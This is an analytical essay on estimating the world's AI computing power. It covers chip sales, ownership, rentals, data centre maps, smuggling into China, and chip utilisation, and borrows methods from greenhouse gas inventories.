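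Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium for its own data centres. In February 2026 it announced that 1.4 million of the second version, Trainium2, had "landed". That could mean delivered or already running, and Epoch AI thinks the difference might be about 10%. A month before the announcement, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. In a note to its data, Epoch AI had said it was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

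The failed estimate used what the IPCC would call new data. Epoch AI worked out from satellite images and Amazon's statements that two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about a million Trainium2 chips in total. It then had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips these sites held. If they did hold a million, their share was about 70% of Amazon's figure for the total, but only 40% of the estimated 2.5 million. The count for the two sites may therefore have been right, and the error may have come from extrapolating to the whole company. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, which lowered its estimate by about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the world total at the time.

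The chain of surrogate data is longer for Google's chips, known as TPUs, than for Nvidia's. Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so there is no sales revenue to divide. It buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design and arranges the manufacturing. Broadcom earned $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year, and custom AI chips made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion. Analysts attribute around 90% of this to Google, so Google spent about $12 billion.

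TPUs have no market price either, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the estimated costs of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit, which it assumes is 50% to 65% of the price. A chip that costs $1,750 to make would sell for $3,500 at the lower margin and $5,000 at the higher one. The same spending buys 30% fewer chips at the higher price.

Epoch AI also has to split Google's spending among several versions of the TPU, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. In January 2026 it revised the split and the profit margins after expert feedback. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their total computing power rose by 36%, because the new split included more of the powerful versions. Broadcom's revenue is also becoming harder to divide among its customers because, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, the company has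 started shipping chips for OpenAI as well.

The estimates for Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the leading AI chips designed in China, depend most on expert judgement. Epoch AI bases its count on the work of outside analysts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips and the investment firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. Epoch AI chose 800,000. It trusts SemiAnalysis most because that firm's work is the most detailed, and it suspects that the government counted only chips made entirely in China.

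Epoch AI converts its figure to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. The range looks too narrow, because the total would be about 150,000 at most if the Commerce Department's number covered every Ascend chip. Epoch AI itself warns that its ranges for the number of Huawei chips are "relatively unprincipled".

The evidence supports the IPCC's preference for existing statistics, but the statistics here are companies' announcements. Unlike a statistical office, which defines its terms and publishes on a schedule, Huang and Amazon each chose what to announce and when, and left outsiders to work out what the numbers covered.

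### The world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the designers it tracks at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier. The total leaves out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, which Epoch AI believes account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. For a single chip in a single quarter, Epoch AI's 90% range typically runs from about two-thirds of its central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate.

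Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026, is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier estimate of 3.3 times per year covered the period since 2022 and so included that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Customers may simply have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not contributed any revenue by the end of July 2026.

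The growth rate can bring the total up to date. About 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025, which is the difference between the total at the end of the year and the total three months earlier. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times per year, they were about 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second, for a total of about 31 million by the middle of the year. Epoch AI's data also show that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Applying that rate to the 12 million sold by mid-2025 also gives 31 million. The two estimates agree, but they use the same sales data, so an error in those data would affect both.

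Growth may have sped up since then. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total.

### From chips sold to chips at work

Inventory compilers can treat fuel sold as fuel burned because customers burn most fuel soon after buying it and sales change slowly. If a country's fuel sales grow by 2% a year, assigning fuel to the wrong quarter changes the result by about 0.5%. Chips, however, may sit unused for months after they are sold, and then they run for years.

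The length of the wait is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it said the time had fallen to weeks. But Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before they reach the company that will run them. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running at that time if the delay was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

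The delay between sale and installation matters because sales are growing quickly. Sales that double every nine months grow by about 26% each quarter, and if they have done so for some time, the total number sold has grown at the same rate. An estimator who assumes no delay will then overestimate the number of chips running by 26% if the true delay is one quarter, and by 59% if it is two. Both errors are larger than the differences between Epoch AI's model and Nvidia's disclosures. Better information about installation times could therefore improve an estimate of the chips running today more than better information about prices would.

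Retirement matters much less for now. Compilers deal with the same problem when they estimate how much gas leaks from refrigerators, because they need to know how many are still in use, which they can work out from past sales and typical lifetimes. Epoch AI thinks AI chips last three to six years, but it doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. The chips it tracked from 2022 come to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so if their owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the world total would have fallen by 1.4%.

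Early failures also have a modest effect, because when sales grow by a factor of 2.5 per year, the average chip is only about a year old. If 5% of chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, the stock would be about 5% smaller. Retirement and failures would matter far more if growth stopped. If sales were constant and chips lasted four years, the total sold over eight years would be twice the number still in use.

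An annual estimate of training compute needs the average number of chips at work during the year, which is much lower than the number at the end of the year. In 2025 the total sold tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents. If the total grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 12 million over the year. If chips also start work one quarter after they are sold, an average of 9.2 million were at work.

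9.2 million × 8,760 hours = 8.1 × 10^10 H100-equivalent hours

Multiplying the 20 million chips sold by the end of the year by the same number of hours would give 1.75 × 10^11 chip-hours, more than twice as many.

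## Locating the chips: owners, countries and data centres

The world total is a poor guide to any one developer's holdings, because companies' shares of it differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owned about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than 3% of the 20 million sold. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google each owned roughly four to seven times as many in Nvidia chips alone. A guess of 5% would be nearly twice xAI's estimated share and less than half of Microsoft's.

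An estimator can split the total among buyers, or find individual data centres and add them up.

### Dividing sales among owners

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it has said several times that a handful of large customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares to fit each company's capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI.

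The largest customers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue is slightly smaller than their share of chips. Suppose they buy half of all chips at a 10% discount. The average price is then 95% of the full price while theirs is 90%, so each dollar buys them 95/90, or about 1.06, times the average number of chips. With a 5% discount, the ratio is about 1.03. Epoch AI raises the large companies' chip counts to correct for this.

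Estimates of Meta's purchases in 2024 give an idea of the error in one owner's share. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Applying that share to the 2.7 million Hopper chips sold that year, and adjusting for the discount, gives about 310,000 chips. The research firm Omdia estimated 224,000, possibly for only part of the year. Meta planned to buy 340,000 but never confirmed that it did. The highest figure is 1.5 times the lowest, whereas Epoch AI's count of all Hopper chips was within 8% of Nvidia's. An error in one owner's share moves chips to another owner without changing the world total, so an accurate total is not evidence that the shares are right.

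Nvidia has also changed the group of customers it describes. In mid-2025 it attributed about half of its data centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it attributed slightly over half to its top five customers, which included Meta. Adding Meta to the earlier figure raises it to about 60%, so the five companies' share fell even though the two reported figures are similar.

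Chips that cloud companies design for themselves are easier to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold up to the end of 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. The rule for TPUs stopped working in 2026, because Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of them directly from Broadcom. If those deliveries go as planned, Anthropic will own 10% to 20% of the year's production.

Epoch AI assigns Nvidia's chips to the owners it can identify and puts the remainder, about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power, under "Other". Much of this probably belongs to smaller cloud companies. Because "Other" is a remainder, mistakes in the rest of the estimates affect it too. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted many of Oracle's chips twice because it had not properly subtracted them from the remainder. The error added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. Correcting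 it brought the owners' total back in line with the total from sales. Comparing these totals can reveal double counting, but not chips credited to the wrong owner.

Timing causes a subtler error. Epoch AI mostly counts xAI's chips when they start running, but counts other companies' chips when Nvidia records the sale. Chips that xAI has bought but not yet installed therefore tend to fall into "Other" for a few months. The world total is still right, but xAI's count is too low.

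### From owners to users

The company that owns the chips often isn't the one that trains models on them. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or part-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the site at 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Crediting these chips to both Oracle and OpenAI would count them twice, for a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

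Epoch AI doesn't measure rentals in its ownership figures, so the estimator has to make a further calculation:

chips used = chips owned − chips rented out + chips rented in

The adjustment can be large. SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since it merged with SpaceX, owns two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that the older one has 276,000 H100-equivalents, and that Anthropic has used all of them since about June 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the newer one has 1.11 million, which SpaceXAI shares with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. In the middle of 2026, SpaceXAI therefore owned about 1.39 million H100-equivalents at the two sites but used at most 1.11 million of them, and possibly far fewer. An inventory for 2026 would credit the older site's chip-hours to SpaceXAI until the end of May and to Anthropic from then on.

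Some companies both rent out computing power and rent it from others. Google owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, yet Bavto (2026) reports that it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026. Google also rents its own chips to other companies, so an estimate of the computing power it uses, if based on the chips it owns, needs to add what it rents from others and subtract what it rents out.

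Rental payments are a poor substitute for a chip count. Bavto reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, which has at least 220,000 chips, or about $7.80 per chip-hour. When Epoch AI checked its figures for the cloud company CoreWeave, it assumed $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $3 for Blackwell chips. At $2, Anthropic's payment would rent about 856,000 chips, nearly four times the number at the site. Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, so the payment may cover more than Colossus 1, which could explain part of the gap.

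### How inventories correct their maps

Land-use inventories often use maps as the source of their activity data. The activity is an area, such as the hectares of forest that became farmland during a year, and the emission factor is the carbon released per hectare. The IPCC's guidelines describe three approaches to finding these areas.

With Approach 1, the compiler knows only the total area under each land use at each date. If a country's forest shrank from 500,000 hectares to 490,000, farmers may have cleared 10,000 hectares, or they may have cleared 60,000 while foresters planted 50,000. The second case would release much more carbon in the short run because young trees absorb it slowly. With Approach 2, the compiler also knows how much land changed from each use to each other use, and so can distinguish these cases. With Approach 3, the compiler follows particular places over time, using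 maps or a grid of sample points.

Ownership figures for chips resemble Approach 1 because they give each company's total at the end of each quarter. A record of which companies rented chips to which others would correspond to Approach 2. A map of data centres with the dates and users of each site would correspond to Approach 3.

*Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) explains why counting the pixels labelled "cleared" on a satellite map gives the wrong area of deforestation. Some pixels labelled "cleared" are still forest, some labelled "forest" have lost their trees, and the two kinds of error are very unlikely to cancel out. To correct the mapped area, the compiler uses a reference sample, picking locations at random, finding out from better evidence what happened at each one, and adjusting the area for the errors found.

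Take an invented region of 1 million hectares, of which the map shows 20,000 as cleared. The compiler checks 600 locations, choosing a separate random sample for each map label:

| Map label | Mapped area (hectares) | Locations checked | Found to be cleared | Estimated cleared area (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 20,000 | 100 | 80 | 16,000 |
| Forest | 980,000 | 500 | 5 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 600 | 85 | 25,800 |

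The map wrongly included 4,000 hectares and missed 9,800, so its pixel count of 20,000 hectares is 22% too low, even though 98.6% of the region is labelled correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when what is being measured is rare. Olofsson gives the example of a map that labels everything as forest in a region where 2% of the forest has gone, which makes it 98% accurate even though it misses all of the loss.

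Unlike a pixel count, the sample also provides a measure of uncertainty. The standard formula gives a 95% range of 25,800 hectares plus or minus about 8,700. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the five missed clearings. Each location checked in the mapped forest represents 1,960 hectares, compared with 200 in the mapped clearings, so finding one more missed clearing would have raised the estimate by nearly 8%. Since missed clearings usually lie close to mapped ones, Olofsson suggests treating a strip around the mapped clearings as a separate area, so that each missed clearing found there represents much less land.

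Such corrections are now routine enough to have an international protocol, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (edited by Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025).

### What the maps of data centres cover

Epoch AI also publishes a map of AI data centres. Its researchers hear of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers estimate the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to its computing equipment, from the number and size of the cooling units. Building and air-quality permits may give the number of generators, and companies sometimes announce how many chips they have installed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking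 Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on permits and company publications alone, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

Estimates of IT power for sites on the map are usually fairly good. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors occur when researchers misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1,500 megawatts (MW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

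A bigger problem is that the map is incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it had 13 sites at its launch and covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44%, across 86 sites, for September 2026. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Dividing the mapped computing power by the map's coverage would give an estimate of the world total. That means multiplying the mapped figure by about 2.2, or by 1.3 to 3.3 across the range for coverage. The estimate could not be used to check the total from chip sales, because Epoch AI used that total to calculate the coverage.

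No public database of data centres appears to have a reference sample that could be used to correct it. Epoch AI has compared some of its estimates with better evidence. Its cooling model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere gave between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. But Epoch could only check sites that had such figures, and it had tuned the model on the same data. More importantly, every site it checked was already in the database, so the comparison can't show how many data centres are missing. In the forest example, this would be like checking only the 20,000 hectares labelled "cleared" and ignoring the other 980,000.

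The missing sites probably differ from the mapped ones. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find but could add up to a lot of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Coverage also varies by country. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, points out that only three of the 86 sites were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Multiplying a country's mapped sites by 2.2 would therefore give a much less reliable total for China than for the United States.

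A proper reference sample would start from a list of places that might hold AI chips. SemiAnalysis sells access to a database of 5,000 facilities, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), and a researcher could check a random selection of those missing from Epoch AI's map. As with forests, a single omission found in the sample could change the estimate a lot. If the researcher checked 200 of roughly 4,900 missing facilities, each would represent about 25 facilities, so finding one with 50,000 H100-equivalents would add more than 1.2 million H100-equivalents to the estimate. Sampling more heavily near known sites, as Olofsson recommends for forests, would help. Epoch AI has already found Amazon and Microsoft data centres while studying a Meta site in the same business park. A facility missing from both databases would remain uncounted.

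### From megawatts to chips

For most sites on the map, the estimator knows the power but not the number of chips. The conversion is a division:

chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

The power per chip has to include a share of the power drawn by other IT equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Its share of the server's other parts, such as ordinary processors and memory, raises this to about 1.275 kilowatts (kW). Other computing and network equipment adds 14%, for a total of 1.454 kW. CoreWeave's accounts support this figure. In 2024 the company added 197,000 chips, nearly all of them H100s or the similar H200s, and 290 MW of capacity, or 1.472 kW per chip.

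Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power in November 2026. It was the second-largest site by power, after Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, but still the largest by computing power. If it contained only H100s, at 1.275 kW each with their servers, it would have about 742,000 of them. Allowing for the power used by other equipment lowers the count to 651,000.

The site has no H100s, however. In its IPO filing, SpaceX listed about 110,000 GB200 processors, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s for the next stage of expansion. Epoch AI believes that stage was complete by June 2026. GB200s and GB300s are B200 and B300 chips in a different kind of server, and Epoch AI counts each as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Including its share of other equipment, a B200 needs about 2.08 kW and a B300 about 2.26 kW, so a mix of one B200 to three B300s averages 2.21 kW.

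| Assumption about Colossus 2 | Power per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s, servers only | 1.275 kW | 742,000 | 742,000 |
| All H100s, with other IT equipment | 1.454 kW | 651,000 | 651,000 |
| Actual mix of chips, number calculated from power | 2.21 kW | 427,000 | 1.08 million |
| Chips listed by the company | 2.15 kW (implied) | 440,000 | 1.11 million |

Assuming all the chips are H100s, even with the better power figure, gives 48% too many chips and 41% too little computing power. The errors go in opposite directions because each newer chip uses more electricity but does more operations per watt. An estimator who knew only the chip mix and the site's power would come within 3% of the company's figures. The match is closer than most sites would allow because SpaceX also disclosed this site's power figures.

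Power figures can also show whether a company is counting chips or modules. Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module containing two B200s, so SpaceX's 110,000 processors could have been 220,000 chips. But the filing lists 210 MW for that group, which would be 0.95 kW per chip, and a B200 is rated at 1.2 kW even without its server. The 110,000 processors must therefore be single chips.

Uncertainty about the type of chip can affect an estimate of computing power more than uncertainty about electrical power. In November 2026 Epoch AI revised its view of which chips were in Huawei's data centre at Wuhu, in eastern China. Its estimate of the site's electrical power fell by 1%, from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimate of the computing power fell from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000. Computing power per megawatt varies even among the largest sites, with about 790 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle and almost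 1,180 at Colossus 2.

The estimator also has to check which kind of power a source reports. A site's total power includes cooling and is typically 20% to 50% higher than its IT power, according to Epoch AI, so using it in place of IT power makes the chip count too high. Average consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity, so using it in place of capacity makes the count too low.

### Smuggled chips and national totals

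Sales records are a poor guide to which country has the chips. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of which build servers for other companies. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia estimated 76% of its data centre revenue from these customers was for buyers in the United States and Europe. That leaves roughly 5% of Nvidia's revenue for Taiwan and everywhere else these companies sell, so an estimator who relied on billing addresses would attribute to Taiwan at least four times as many chips as it has.

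Inventories use a territorial rule, so each chip counts toward the total of the country where it is located. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's total, and chips smuggled into China count toward China's.

The legal part of China's total is fairly well known. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates legal purchases from foreign companies at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. These include about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which are so slow at training that they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The purchases don't include chips made by Huawei and other Chinese companies, which add to China's total.

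Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its own figures with earlier ones from ChinaTalk and from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges, they are:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
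| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree partly about which types of chip were smuggled. For the two years combined, Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% higher because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells.

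The low end of Epoch AI's range is close to the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. The high end depends on how much smuggling remains undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter has been detected, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its server, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 80,000 chips, equivalent to 80,000 H100s if all were Hoppers or 200,000 if all were Blackwells. The discrepancy makes large-scale smuggling more plausible but doesn't establish the total, because the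 figures cover only one trade route and the two countries' records may differ for reasons other than smuggling.

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in China's total. Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips raises the total to about 1.9 million, with a range of 1.5 million to 2.8 million even if the 1.2 million figure is exact. CNAS (2025) likewise estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

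The world total already includes smuggled chips, but an estimator who overlooked smuggling would count them in other countries' totals. If Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is right, this error would make China's total about 35% too low and the total for the rest of the world less than 4% too high.

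## Converting chip time into operations

The conversion factor from chip-hours to training compute is the chip's peak speed times its utilisation. The chip's maker publishes the peak speed. Utilisation differs from one training run to the next, and developers seldom publish it, so outsiders usually assume a typical value, much as people compiling greenhouse gas inventories use a default emission factor.

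### What utilisation measures

Engineers call this quantity model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as:

utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak speed

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek published almost everything needed for the calculation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper about the hardware, reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so at the usual six operations per parameter, each token takes 222 billion FLOP. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

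1,540 × 2.22 × 10^11 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 0.35

DeepSeek's own figures for the same measurement are 38.9% and 43.7%. The difference comes from attention, which the six-operation formula mostly leaves out. The 38.9% includes the operations that relate each token to earlier ones, and the 43.7% also includes relations to later tokens, which the model doesn't use. The highest of the three figures is 1.26 times the lowest, though all three describe the same chips running at the same speed.

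Developers can also miscount operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, describes a 288-chip job whose software reported 54% utilisation, making it look like one of the company's most efficient. Counters on the chips showed 26%. The software had used the wrong number of operations per token for that model's unusual design.

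The counters record the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix-multiplication units are active. Pedersen and colleagues multiply this share by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum, so a chip whose units are active half the time at 90% of maximum clock speed scores 45%. After a correction for wasted operations, the result came within two percentage points of the true utilisation in controlled tests.

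An ordinary log of a chip's busy time is much less useful. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* points out that a chip waiting for data from memory can still register as busy. An estimator who read "95% busy" in a cloud company's log as 95% utilisation could overstate the compute by a factor of two or more.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Epoch AI notes that memory has sped up more slowly than arithmetic. If a chip can do more operations per second but receives data no faster, its utilisation falls.

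Chips also have to exchange data, because a large model doesn't fit on one. DeepSeek (2024) found that this communication would take about as long as the computation. Doing one after the other would have halved the speed, so its engineers had the chips do both at once.

DeepSeek's chips still spent some time waiting. The model's layers were divided among groups of chips that worked in sequence, like stations on an assembly line, so the later groups had nothing to do until the first batch reached them. This idle time took up about 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step, or 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the idle share at 15% to 25% for a typical setup with four groups. It also says that assigning a job to chips scattered at random around a 512-chip cluster can make training two to three times slower.

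When a chip fails, the whole run may have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Erben and colleagues report that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%. The loss was larger for Beam, a language model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its utilisation was 21% while pre-training (the main phase of training, on a large body of text) ran steadily, but 18% with restarts included. Restarts therefore reduced output by about a seventh.

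The estimator needs to know whether a published chip-hour total includes time lost to failures. DeepSeek reported that pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, and that each trillion tokens took 180,000. Since 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly 2.664 million, the company probably calculated the total from the speed of a smooth run. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to failures, and the estimator should use the utilisation for steady running.

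Recomputation also lowers utilisation. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter to eight. Utilisation includes only the original six, so a chip working at 53% of its peak would have a utilisation of 40%.

Other losses are smaller. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any incomplete block with zeros. For large matrices, Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2% to 3% to the operations on average when the dimensions suited the blocks, and about 5% when they didn't. Chips also slow their clocks to limit heat and power use.

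Some chips can't reach their advertised speed. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper hardware, tested Nvidia's L40S on a single large multiplication, which is close to an ideal task. The chip reached 270 trillion operations per second, three-quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. But a consumer chip, the 5060 Ti, reached 108% of its supposed peak.

### Published values

Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for training language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs. The values that developers, researchers and journalists have published are more spread out:

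| Model or group of chips | Chip | Year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | V100 | 2020 | 25% |
| LaMDA (Google) | TPU v3 | 2022 | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 2024 | 35% (39% or 44% with attention) |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | B300 | 2026 | 18% with restarts |
| Training jobs on Nvidia's internal clusters | Various Nvidia chips | 2026 | About 20% on average |
| xAI's chips | Various Nvidia chips | 2026 | About 11% |
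| RankMixer, a recommendation model | A800 | 2026 | 1.4% |

The figures for Nvidia and xAI are averages over many jobs. Pedersen and colleagues write that Nvidia's reviewers considered utilisation of 35% to 50% healthy, but found an average of about 20% over two weeks. Only about a fifth of the workloads on those clusters reported their utilisation, so the true average could be quite different.

The xAI figure of 11% comes from an internal memo. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips at the time. A researcher at a rival firm called 11% appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

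A company's average utilisation is a poor guide to utilisation in its largest run, because engineers usually give that run the most attention. The xAI average may also include idle chips. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to researchers using many chips in a burst and then far fewer while they study the results. An estimator who used 11% and also deducted idle time in the training share could subtract the same hours twice.

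Figures for single runs probably err in the other direction, because a developer has more reason to publish a high utilisation than a low one. Ezcurra warns inventory compilers about a similar bias in methane measurements from coal mines. Mine operators may measure methane only as a safety check when they suspect high levels, so the average reading overstates the mine's usual emissions.

Utilisation figures for language models don't apply to other kinds of model. RankMixer, which *EvoSkillRec* (2026) used as a baseline, ranks items that a user might like. Models of this type spend much of their time looking up stored values and do little arithmetic. Assuming 35% utilisation would overstate RankMixer's training compute by a factor of about 24.

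### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the time goes into generating the attempts. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the active parameters from memory again for each one. Processing many attempts together lets them share each read, but chips generating text still tend to spend more time waiting for memory than chips training on finished text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls the speed of generation a critical bottleneck.

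No developer appears to have published the utilisation of a large reinforcement-learning run, but a simple calculation shows how generation lowers the average. Suppose chips achieve 35% while training and 5% while generating (the 5% is invented), and that the model trains once on every token it generates. At two operations per parameter for generation and six for training, the time needed for each token is proportional to:

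generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

training: 6 ÷ 0.35 = 17

Generation therefore accounts for 70% of the time but only a quarter of the operations. Average utilisation is 8 ÷ 57, or 14%.

For Beam, this uncertainty matters more than any other part of the conversion factor. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection AI pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have needed around 2.1 million chip-hours at 18% utilisation. The company then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, this stage used 7.1 million chip-hours, more than three times as many as pre-training.

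A GB300 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The result depends on the utilisation assumed for reinforcement learning:

| Assumed utilisation | Reinforcement learning | Total with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10.5% | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 18% | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

These totals leave out Beam's other training stages. Even so, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls in the middle of the range, and outsiders have no published figure to help them choose between the rows.

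### Number formats

A chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits, because the circuits for multiplying short numbers are smaller. Halving the bits typically doubles the peak speed. This changes both the peak speed and the matching utilisation in the hardware-based formula, but Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI still count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one towards the total.

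DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the matrix multiplications in DeepSeek-V3. It kept attention and a few other sensitive parts in 16-bit or 32-bit format. The parameter-based formula gives the training compute for the main phase without any reference to the format:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, or 3.4 × 10^14 per second. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right total if the estimator multiplies it by the matching peak. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could easily combine them wrongly:

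| Peak speed used | Utilisation used | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Almost none |
| 8-bit | 17% | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Almost none |
| 8-bit | 35% | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Twice too high |
| 16-bit | 17% | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Half the true value |

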